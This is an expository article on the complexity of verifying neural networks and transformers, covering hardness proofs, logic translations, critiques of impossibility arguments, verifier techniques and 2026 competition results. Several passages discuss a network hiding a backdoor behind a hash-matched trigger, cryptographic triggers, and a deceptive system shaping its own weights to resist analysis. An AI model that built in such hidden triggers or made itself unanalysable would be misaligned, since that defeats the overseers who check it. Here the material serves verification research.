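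The cutting argument also fails with a mask, because two positions with the same token have different texts before them. Their vectors may therefore differ, and the number of different vectors can become exponential. This can make the problem harder, as the next result shows.

### How a small transformer can require an enormous text

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers that use unique hard attention and get information about position only from masks. For the lower bound, they build transformers that accept only texts containing a long count.

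Their introductory example counts with four bits. The transformer accepts only texts of this form:

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#

Each block has a four-bit number, a letter and a separator. The numbers must count from 0 to 15, and only certain letters may follow each other. In this example, if one block has b, the next must have a or c, and if one has a or c, the next must have b.

Checking this takes only local comparisons. Early layers copy each block's four bits to its separator. At each separator, attention then selects the nearest earlier separator, which is possible with a strict future mask if ties go to the latest position. The new number is one more than the old one if any 1s at the right end have become 0s, the next bit to the left has changed from 0 to 1, and all other bits are the same, as in 0111 and 1000. Another head compares each letter with the previous letter. Two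 more checks confirm that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111.

With four bits, the accepted texts have 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With n bits there are 2^n blocks, so the length of the text grows as a single exponential in n, while the transformer grows only polynomially. Twenty bits already require a text of about 23 million symbols.

The second exponential comes from restarting the counter. After the last number, the count returns to zero and a new row begins. The number in each block now gives its column, so the text describes a grid with 2^n columns and any number of rows. Tiles replace the letters. Each tile has a label on each of its four edges, and neighbouring tiles must have the same label on the edge they share.

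To compare a tile with the one in the same column of the previous row, the transformer must find a separator 2^n blocks earlier. It searches for the same column number because it can't count that far directly. The attention score is the number of bits on which two column numbers agree, so it reaches n only when they are identical. Many earlier rows contain the same column number, so ties are broken in favour of the latest position, which is in the previous row. If the best score is below n, the column number has not occurred before, so the tile is in the first row and the transformer checks the border instead.

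Deciding whether a valid grid with 2^n columns exists is EXPSPACE-complete. As with the triangles, each row can represent a computer's memory, but now the memory has exponentially many cells. Translating the tiling problem into a transformer takes polynomial time, so satisfiability is at least as hard as the tiling problem. EXPSPACE contains problems outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability exists, whether or not P equals NP.

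The same construction shows how long the shortest accepted text can be. Bergsträßer and colleagues start from a machine that writes 2^n zeros into its memory and keeps adding 1 to this binary number until every bit is 1, which takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. Each step becomes a row of the grid, so the shortest text accepted by the resulting transformer, whose size is polynomial in n, has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 9, this number has 155 digits. A property can therefore be false even though every counterexample is too long to write down, so the short certificates of the previous section do not exist here.

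Checking whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. A developer would face this problem when trying to prove that compressing a model had not changed its answers.

The construction relies on finding the latest matching position. If every layer has a strict future mask and ties go to the earliest position instead, attention always selects the first row that contains a given column number. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a NEXP upper bound for these transformers. The same bound holds in the reverse case, where positions attend only to later positions and ties go to the latest one.

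### From transformers to logic and automata

The upper bounds for unique hard attention come from translating the transformer into linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how hardware and software behave over time. Its formulas describe positions in a sequence, using operators such as "at some earlier position" and "since". For example, a formula for the texts ab, abab, ababab and so on requires that the last letter is b, an a comes directly before every b, and a b comes directly before every a except the first.

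Bergsträßer and colleagues first show that every number in the transformer's computation has at most polynomially many bits, however long the text is, so there are at most exponentially many possible vectors. For each layer and each possible vector, they write a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the layer produces that vector. The formula for an attention layer is, in effect, true when an earlier position has the selected vector, every position since then has a lower score, and no position before that one has a higher score.

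The complete formula has exponential length. An algorithm can decide whether some text satisfies a formula using memory polynomial in the formula's length, so exponential memory is enough to decide whether the transformer accepts some text. If ties go to the earliest position, the formula needs only the operator "at some earlier position". Satisfiability is NP-complete for such formulas, and because the formula is exponentially long, this gives the NEXP bound.

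*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that these transformers recognise the same sets of texts as linear temporal logic. These star-free sets include "some a's followed by some b's" but not "an even number of a's and nothing else". The paper's translation is older and produces longer formulas. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, it turns the transformer into a program in a small language called B-RASP, and then into a formula whose size can be doubly exponential in that of the transformer.

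Many verification tools work with finite automata instead of formulas. A finite automaton reads a text one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of finitely many. Checking whether an automaton accepts any text is easy, because it only requires searching for a path from the starting state to an accepting one. But converting a formula into an automaton can add another exponential increase in size.

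A doubly exponential formula followed by an exponential conversion gives an automaton of up to triply exponential size. This estimate is inferred from the two steps and is not a published theorem about transformers. It is also unrelated to the 3EXP bound for arithmetic with powers of e. Testing the older formula directly might not be faster, since that takes doubly exponential memory and so up to triply exponential time.

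The 2025 translation removes one exponential, and Bergsträßer and colleagues state the combined result that every transformer of this kind has an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size. No translation can guarantee much smaller automata, because an automaton that accepts at least one text accepts one no longer than its number of states. The transformers whose shortest accepted text has 2^(2^n) symbols therefore need automata with about that many states.

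Verification is hard because a small transformer can describe a set of texts that only an enormous automaton can describe. The difficulty doesn't come from recognising complicated sets, since automata can recognise every set that these transformers can, and more.

### What carries over to fixed-precision softmax

Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that softmax is the only one of the three kinds of attention widely used in practice. Real hardware also has fixed precision, so the most relevant model combines softmax attention with fixed precision.

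Bergsträßer and colleagues describe their results as applying to fixed-precision transformers. Their lower bound does hold when every number is an integer with a fixed number of bits, but it assumes unique hard attention. Transformers with unique hard attention can recognise everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, so any limit on what they recognise also applies to the softmax ones. This argument does not extend to hardness, because the hard instances may be transformers that no softmax transformer of similar size can imitate. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave to future work how compactly softmax transformers can describe sets of texts.

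Verification is probably easier for softmax transformers. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, prove that fixed-precision softmax transformers with a strict future mask recognise exactly the sets definable in temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". The grid construction relies on referring to the most recent match, and this logic has no general way to do that.

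Yang and colleagues use this to bound the length of the shortest text a transformer accepts. They translate each such transformer into an exponentially long formula that uses only this operator. If such a formula is true of some text, it is true of one whose length is polynomial in the formula's length. So a transformer that accepts any text at all accepts one of at most exponential length, rather than doubly exponential. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess that text and check it in exponential time, which puts satisfiability in NEXP.

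The shortest text that a transformer accepts is sometimes exponentially long. A single layer with p bits of precision can recognise the texts that contain at least 2^p copies of the letter a. At 16 bits, the shortest such text has 65,536 tokens, which would fit into a context window of 256,000. The upper bound on the length of the shortest accepted text is far larger, because its exponent grows with the transformer's width and depth as well as its precision.

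The difficulty of verifying a transformer that may read text of any length depends on the precision inside attention. If the transformer rounds attention weights to a fixed number of bits, it can react to only a limited number of positions at once and cannot distinguish counts beyond some threshold. If the precision may grow with the logarithm of the text's length, the transformer can compare exact counts, and verification becomes undecidable.

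These theorems differ from running code in two ways. Floating-point addition can give different results when the order of the terms changes, so Bergsträßer and colleagues limit their claim about fixed precision to a fixed order of evaluation. Language models also usually let each position attend to itself, whereas the theorems assume a strict mask, which prevents this. Li and Cotterell prove that without positional encodings, the usual mask makes transformers strictly weaker. For example, they cannot tell whether a text starts with two b's, because averaging two identical vectors gives the same vector, so "b" and "bb" produce the same output. When Li and Cotterell trained such a transformer on this task, its accuracy averaged 74.4% and never exceeded 95.8%.

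## What do these bounds say about a particular trained model?

These bounds alone imply very little about a particular trained model. They describe how the computational resources needed for verification grow across infinite families of networks, whereas a developer has only one network. Some real models may turn out to be impossible for anyone to verify, but that does not follow from the theorems that verifying transformers is EXPSPACE-hard or undecidable.

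### From a family of networks to one network

Upper bounds, such as the 3EXP bound for arithmetic with powers of e, are not evidence that a particular trained model is hard to verify, because they limit the running time of one algorithm and don't show that any instance is hard.

Concluding that a particular trained model is hard to verify requires a lower bound that applies to that model. EXPSPACE-hardness shows only that some transformers are hard to verify, such as those built to encode tiling problems, and it implies nothing about a transformer that encodes no such problem.

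Worst-case hardness is a property of a family of questions, so it isn't meaningful for one network and one specification. The answer to that single question is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. This doesn't help a developer, who can't tell which program is right.

A developer wants a proof, though, and undecidability limits what can be proved about single networks. Suppose a sound set of axioms that a program can list could prove every true claim of the form "this transformer accepts no text". A program could then search through all proofs and all texts in parallel, and it would always find either a proof that the transformer accepts nothing or a text that it accepts. This would contradict undecidability. So for any such set of axioms, there is a particular transformer that accepts no text although the axioms cannot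 prove it.

This obstacle disappears if precision is fixed or text length is limited. The problem is then decidable, which means an algorithm can always find the answer, and a complete record of its run proves that answer. The remaining difficulty is the length of the proof.

### What a context window rules out

To prove EXPSPACE-hardness, Bergsträßer and colleagues build transformers that check very long counts. In one family, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 5, this is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. A model with a context window of one million tokens could read less than 1/4,000 of that text. The claim "this transformer accepts nothing" would therefore hold for every text the model can read, even though it is false in the theorem, which doesn't limit the length of the text.

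The actual texts are even longer, because each step of the count fills a whole row of a grid. For n = 4, the grid has at least 65,536 rows and 16 columns, and each cell takes at least six symbols, for a total of about 6.3 million. So with a window of one million tokens, the construction could matter only for n = 3 or less.

A length limit also restores short certificates, because any text that violates the specification must fit in the window. Finding such a text may still be hard, since the problem remains NP-complete.

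A proof about short texts does not automatically extend to longer ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) calculate a length C such that if two transformers agree on every text up to that length, they agree on all texts. Their result covers fixed-precision softmax transformers with a strict future mask and no positional encoding.

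C is the smaller of two quantities. One includes a factor equal to the number of values that the number format can store, raised to the power of the attention head's dimension plus one. With 16-bit numbers and heads of dimension 128, this factor alone is 2^2064, which has 622 digits. The other quantity depends on the numbers of layers and token types, and for 32 layers and 50,000 token types it exceeds 10^100 even if the constant for the number format is only 1. But C is an upper bound, so two models that differ may well do so on a much shorter text.

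### Finite but too large to search

Checking a model on every possible input can be infeasible even when the number of inputs is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A computer that ran the model a billion billion times a second would need more than 200 billion times the age of the universe to try them all.

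However, a large number of inputs does not by itself make a problem hard. The hand proof in the first section covered infinitely many inputs with one short calculation, and linear programs search infinite regions in polynomial time. Both work because the function has a simple form over a large region. The question is whether a trained network also has structure that a verifier can use.

### Networks with few inputs

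The encoding of 3-SAT in one hidden layer uses one input per variable, so large instances need many inputs. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry prove that if the number of inputs is fixed, the time needed to verify a ReLU network with one hidden layer is polynomial in the number of neurons.

Each hidden ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each region. With two inputs, 100 neurons create at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, although the neurons have 2^100, or about 10^30, on/off combinations. The algorithm skips the combinations that no input produces and solves one linear program per output condition in each region.

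The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 100 neurons and the 784 pixels of a small grey-scale image, the bound is the full 2^100. A language model reading ten tokens, each represented by a vector of 4,000 numbers, has 40,000 inputs. The result is therefore useful mainly for controllers that read a few sensors.

Depth is another limit. Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minima and maxima. One can rewrite any ReLU network in this form, but a deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces, which would make the rewritten network exponentially larger. Bournez and colleagues' construction shows that deep networks remain hard to verify even with few inputs.

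### The precedent of SAT solvers

SAT, which extends 3-SAT to logical formulas of any form, was the first problem proved NP-complete. Yet engineers routinely check chip designs with SAT solvers, which can often handle formulas with millions of variables. Such formulas have a lot of structure, so choosing values for a few variables usually determines many others.

The same solvers can fail on small formulas. A standard example is the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. People see immediately that this is impossible, but the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers needs exponentially many steps to prove it, so even a few dozen pigeons can be too many for these solvers.

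SAT solving thus shows that many very large instances of an NP-complete problem can be easy to solve. Whether trained networks are also easy to verify is an empirical question.

### Measured running times

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 38 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each classifier, König chose 100 images and asked whether its answer stayed the same when every pixel could change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each verifier had one hour per query and ran only on the types of network it supports.

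The table gives the results for ReLU networks without max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several values. Each row covers 2,500 queries. The verifiers in the CPU rows ran on one processor core, and those in the GPU rows ran on a graphics card.

| Networks and verifiers | Solved by at least one verifier | Solved by all verifiers | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five CPU verifiers | 1,913 | 42 | 169 | 1,744 |
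| MNIST, three GPU verifiers | 2,308 | 948 | 128 | 2,180 |
| CIFAR-10, five CPU verifiers | 972 | 0 | 946 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU verifiers | 2,364 | 1,048 | 2,262 | 102 |

The verifier αβ-CROWN typically either solved a query within seconds or failed to solve it within an hour, much as a SAT solver does. It solved 2,247 of the 2,308 MNIST queries that at least one GPU verifier solved. König reports an average running time of 96 seconds, but this counts each failure as a full hour. Without the failures, the average is about one second. The same calculation for VeriNet, the best CPU verifier on MNIST, gives about 50 seconds.

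Difficulty also depended on the verifier. Of the MNIST queries, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU verifiers, but only 42 were solved by all five. Some failures had nothing to do with computational difficulty, such as when one verifier could not read the input format of some networks. A timeout in one verifier is therefore weak evidence that a query is hard for every method.

The success rate on CIFAR-10 is high mainly because most of the properties were false, and the verifiers only had to find a counterexample for those. The GPU verifiers found no counterexample for 238 queries and proved the property for 102 of these, or 43%. On MNIST, the corresponding share was 92%.

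All 79 classifiers came from verification research, and their developers had trained many of them to be robust, so they may be easier to verify than typical networks. They are also tiny compared with language models. A theorem about average difficulty would avoid this sampling problem, but it would need a probability distribution over trained networks, and there is no simple description of what training produces.

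### Would training produce the hard cases?

The hardness proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues requires transformers that encode large counters. They say it is unknown whether training can find such compact solutions, and that the experimental evidence is mixed.

Training seems unlikely to find their longest counters. For n = 5, every text that the counting transformer accepts has billions of symbols, so ordinary training data would not contain one. On all shorter texts, it behaves exactly like a transformer that rejects everything, so the data would not favor it over that one. If training did produce such a counter, ordinary tests would not detect it, for the same reason.

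Experiments on smaller counting tasks also suggest that transformers have trouble learning counters. Transformers trained on the parity task, which is to decide whether a text contains an even number of a's, fail on texts longer than those in their training data. An easier version allows at most k a's. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that transformers fail to generalise to longer texts on this version even for k = 50, although the theory based on the counting language C-RASP predicted that they would learn it.

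Zetzsche and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the number of training texts needed. The bound is exponential in k for bounded parity, but polynomial for checking only whether there are more than k a's. In their experiments, transformers generalise much better on the second task. Because the exponential bound is only an upper bound, it does not prove that bounded parity needs so many examples, but it is consistent with the failures.

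Large models may be hard to verify even without counters. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 10,000 ReLUs per layer for each token, and a verifier can tell whether all but 1% of them are on or off. That leaves 3,200 undecided ReLUs for a single token, and the number of possible on/off combinations has 964 digits. A good verifier would not try them all, but it would need another way to rule them out.

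Someone could also deliberately build a network that is hard to verify. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and other logic gates are just as simple. A ReLU network can therefore compute the widely used cryptographic hash function SHA-256, whose standard circuits have well over 100,000 gates.

Suppose such a network misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals a stored value. To find a counterexample, a verifier would have to invert the hash function, which nobody knows how to do in practice. No known method could verify this network, even though it would be far smaller than a language model. Nobody has proved that inverting the function is hard, but decades of failed attempts suggest that it is.

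### Arguments that nobody can verify AI safety

Some papers use theorems like these to argue that verifying the safety of advanced AI is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". Two directly concern verification. They hold that checking safety is coNP-complete and that safe networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights. The other three concern the rarity of disasters in training data, the amount of information in safety rules, and a conflict between training for capability and training for safety.

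The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Capable systems can represent arbitrary yes/no functions.
- Safety means that no input ever causes a catastrophe.
- A higher error rate never lowers the risk.
- Society tolerates fewer errors as systems become more powerful.

The coNP-hardness proof takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system whose inputs are the possible assignments of true or false to those variables. The system acts safely on an input exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. It is therefore safe on all 2^m inputs only if the formula is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete. The reduction is sound, but like the 3-SAT encoding, it is about a family of systems built for the proof.

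Yao extends the result to systems that may make a few errors. If the formula is not always true, the system fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so the proof works only for tolerated error rates below 2^−m. A tolerance of one in a billion is in this range only when m is at most 29, which contradicts Yao's claim that it is in the range for any sufficiently complex system. When m is that small, a computer can easily try every input, since there are at most 2^29, or about 537 million. For larger m, the theorem does not apply to this tolerance, and about three billion random tests without a failure would support an error rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence.

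The measure-zero result also fails when errors are allowed. Yao states that for every positive ε, the networks with an error rate of at most ε have measure zero. But every network has an error rate of at most 1, so for ε = 1 the set of all networks would have no volume. The proof wrongly treats the networks that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. The claim also contradicts the paper's own experiment, in which 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

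Another of Yao's theorems concerns systems with a hidden trigger based on a secret cryptographic key. Yao argues that detecting the trigger would require breaking the cryptography. But these systems misbehave on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the problem. Random tests are very unlikely to find the trigger in the SHA-256 example, because it is extremely rare.

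To the objection that worst-case results may not reflect typical difficulty, Yao replies that a highly capable system would search for edge cases, which makes every deployment a worst case. This is a good reason to demand safe behaviour on every input. In complexity theory, however, the worst case means the networks that are hardest to verify. To make the hardness result relevant, Yao would have to show that the system's network is one of these, for instance because a deceptive system had influenced its own training to make its weights hard to analyse. Yao discusses deceptive systems only as a reason to distrust tests.

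The paper is dated June 2025 and names no journal or conference. It reports that a formal check of its main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, is still in progress.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint on Zenodo, relies on undecidability, mainly through Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier for general AI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once.

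This conclusion applies to a verifier that must handle every system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the question for one fixed finite system and that not every specification is intractable. Similarly, in ordinary software, programmers have proved a compiler and an operating-system kernel correct, even though Rice's theorem applies to the languages they used.

A family of problems is easily confused with a single instance. For example, the link between chess and whether P equals PSPACE concerns boards of every size, so even a complete solution for the 8 by 8 board would not settle that question. Gumbau Mezquita confuses the two in writing that finding an efficient algorithm for ordinary chess is equivalent to settling it.

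The preprint also proves that, for systems that rewrite themselves according to certain rules, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will keep a given safety property. This is Rice's theorem applied to the rewriting rule. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a developer can still try to verify each new version before running it, although the system then has to wait for the verifier.

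A further theorem shows that a system can pass the checks of any verifier that only observes its behaviour on finitely many inputs, by behaving well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere. This limits what testing can establish. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs, but a verifier that reads the network's weights doesn't have to inspect inputs one by one. The proof by hand in the first section used the weights to cover every input in the region without running the network on any of them.

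## How do working verifiers avoid the exponential search, and what sizes do they reach?

Working verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output, and they split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose to decide the claim. In the field's annual competition in 2026, the leading tool decided 94% of the queries in the main track. The largest network it proved a property of had 138 million parameters.

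According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), computing a network's exact output range often takes exponential time, while computing a simpler region that contains the range often takes polynomial time. The second approach is incomplete, because the simpler region may contain forbidden outputs that the network never produces.

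A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods differ:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The claim that h(x) never exceeds 0.6 is true because h is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. With one input, a graph is enough to check this, but a verifier needs a method that also works with thousands of inputs.

### Interval bounds

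Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. With these ranges, h could be as large as 1 − 2·0 = 1, which is too high to prove the claim. As in the first section, the bound is loose because it combines values that the two units never have at the same x.

Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, but the bounds leave out how units depend on each other, and the resulting error can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose one layer computes the sum and the difference of two inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer does the same with the results. The second layer's outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true outputs lie between −2 and 2, but the interval bounds are −4 and 4, which is twice as wide. Each further pair of such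 layers doubles this ratio, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid this particular error by describing each unit as a function of the inputs instead of as a range. In the sum-and-difference example, x₂ then cancels, so the bounds are exact for any number of layers.

ReLUs are harder because they are not linear. Let z be the number a ReLU receives, and let l and u be its lower and upper bounds. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and returns z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and returns 0. In between, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

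αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so it is the lowest straight line that stays above the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier may choose any slope α between 0 and 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

In the example, h adds the first ReLU, so an upper bound on h needs that unit's upper line, (x + 1)/2. It subtracts the second ReLU, so it needs that unit's lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together they give:

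h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

With α = 0, the right-hand side is 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1 at x = 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. In general, the bound is 1 − α for α up to 0.25 and 3α for larger α, so 0.25 is the best choice. Setting α = 1 would give a bound of 3, much worse than the interval bound.

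Verifiers find good slopes with gradient methods like those used in training. This technique is called α-CROWN because it extends CROWN, a method for computing linear bounds. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time and still be sound.

No slope proves the claim in this example, because the enclosing lines allow a combination of outputs that the network never produces. At x = 0.5, they allow the first ReLU to return 0.75, although it returns 0.5, and the second to return 0, which gives h = 0.75.

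### What linear bounds cost in a deep network

In a deep network, CROWN starts with the output, written as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each of those units with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. This turns the bound into a linear expression in the previous layer's units, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain. The largest value of the final expression over a box of inputs is easy to find, because it occurs when inputs with positive coefficients are at their upper limits and those with negative coefficients are at their lower limits.

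The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to bound every earlier ReLU in the same way. Each of these bounds needs its own pass back to the inputs. For L layers of n units, this takes about ½L²n³ multiplications, compared with about Ln² for running the network.

For example, running a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 units takes about 10 million multiplications. Computing interval bounds for it takes about 20 million, and computing linear bounds takes about 45 billion, which a graphics card can do in a fraction of a second. A verifier can save work by computing intervals first and using linear bounds only for the units that intervals leave undecided.

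### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each case separately. This is called branch and bound. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two cases:

- For x between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are off, so h is 0.
- For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is on and returns x. The second is still undecided, so h(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α. With α = 0.5, the bound is 0.5.

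Both bounds are below 0.6, and the two cases cover every allowed input, so the claim is proved. The best slope for the second ReLU has changed from 0.25 to 0.5, which is why verifiers optimise the slopes again after a split.

| Method | Upper bound on h | Cost for L layers of n units |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | About 2Ln² multiplications |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | About ½L²n³ |
| Linear bounds, best α | 0.75 | At least ½L²n³ for each optimisation step |
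| Branch and bound | 0.5 | The cost of the linear bounds for each case |

Where a verifier splits affects how many splits it needs. After a split at x = −0.5, the best linear bound for the right-hand part is about 0.667, so the verifier would have to split again. Verifiers therefore use rules of thumb to predict which split will improve the bounds most.

With few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges, as here. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph would give more than 10^924 boxes, so for images, verifiers usually split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off.

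A condition such as "this ReLU is off" typically cuts diagonally through the box of inputs, so the verifier can't express it by shrinking the box. β-CROWN handles such conditions by adding a term to the bound. Suppose the verifier splits the example on the second ReLU and considers the case where it is off, so x ≤ 0.5. Then h(x) = ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, and this bound reaches 1 over the full range from −1 to 1. If β ≥ 0, then β(0.5 − x) is never negative in this case, so adding it keeps the bound valid. With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound falls to 0.75. If the verifier also recomputes the first ReLU's range using x ≤ 0.5, the bound falls to 0.5.

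### Why most cases never arise

As noted earlier, k undecided ReLUs can mean up to 2^k cases. For 30 ReLUs, that is about a billion.

Good bounds reduce this number even before the first split, because they show that many ReLUs are always on or always off. After a split, the verifier doesn't need to split a case further once its bound proves the claim. If every split of the 30 ReLUs produced one case that the bounds could settle immediately, the verifier would examine only 31 final cases. If it always had to split ten times before the bounds were good enough, it would examine 1,024 final cases.

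The example has four on/off combinations, but the verifier only has to check two cases. If the first ReLU is off, the second must be off too. If the first is on, it doesn't matter whether the second is on or off.

Verifiers can also tighten the bounds by using facts about several ReLUs at once. In the example, ReLU(x) exceeds ReLU(x − 0.5) by at most 0.5, because their inputs differ by 0.5. Since h is this difference minus another ReLU(x − 0.5), which is never negative, h is at most 0.5. This proves the claim without any split. Such extra inequalities are called cutting planes, and in a large network it is hard to find useful ones among the enormous number of candidates.

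None of this removes the worst case, because verification remains NP-hard.

The number of undecided ReLUs also depends on how a network is written. Suppose z always lies between 1 and 3. A network can pass z through one ReLU that is always on, or compute ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2. Both give z, but the second version has two undecided ReLUs. A tool called ReluSplitter makes similar rewrites, turning decided ReLUs into undecided ones without changing the function, to create harder test problems for verifiers.

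### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries, and the time limits averaged about 140 seconds per query. The organisers ran 13 tools on equally priced rented machines, most with one graphics card. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

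| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of queries decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN combines the methods described above and runs them on a graphics card. It also decided all 245 queries in a second track for less widely supported benchmarks, although 154 of those answers were counterexamples. It had led the previous year as well, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) credited it with 2,575 decided queries in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. Both reports conclude that the best tools now use linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards.

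NeuralSAT adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to a violation, it records the states responsible and skips every later case that contains all of them.

Vibecheck came second, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It received no penalties in the main track, while other tools received them for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, including 94 for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

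SuperSimple's results show how much a verifier can prove from bounds without branching. Ladner and colleagues include it as a deliberately basic tool that first searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on a benchmark of malware classifiers, but 54 of 139 on the collision-avoidance networks in the next table. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and some benchmarks leave out the queries that CROWN can settle alone.

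### Which networks the tools can handle

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query (average) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | About 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
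| Encoded 3-SAT formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100–35,000 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
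| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much the tools have improved. Each network has 300 ReLUs and advises pilots how to turn. When Katz and colleagues introduced the networks as a test for Reluplex, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 queries within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds on each query it proved.

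The 3-SAT networks use almost the same encoding as the NP-hardness proof described earlier. Four tools still decided all 100 queries, and α,β-CROWN usually took a second or less per query. The formulas were random and had at most 100 variables, and such formulas are also easy for SAT solvers.

α,β-CROWN's overall share of 93.8% depends on the choice of benchmarks. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters, and without those queries the share falls to 90.9%. The tool's developers also proposed several of the benchmarks, and all teams could tune their settings to the benchmarks. However, some proposers removed easy queries to make their benchmarks harder.

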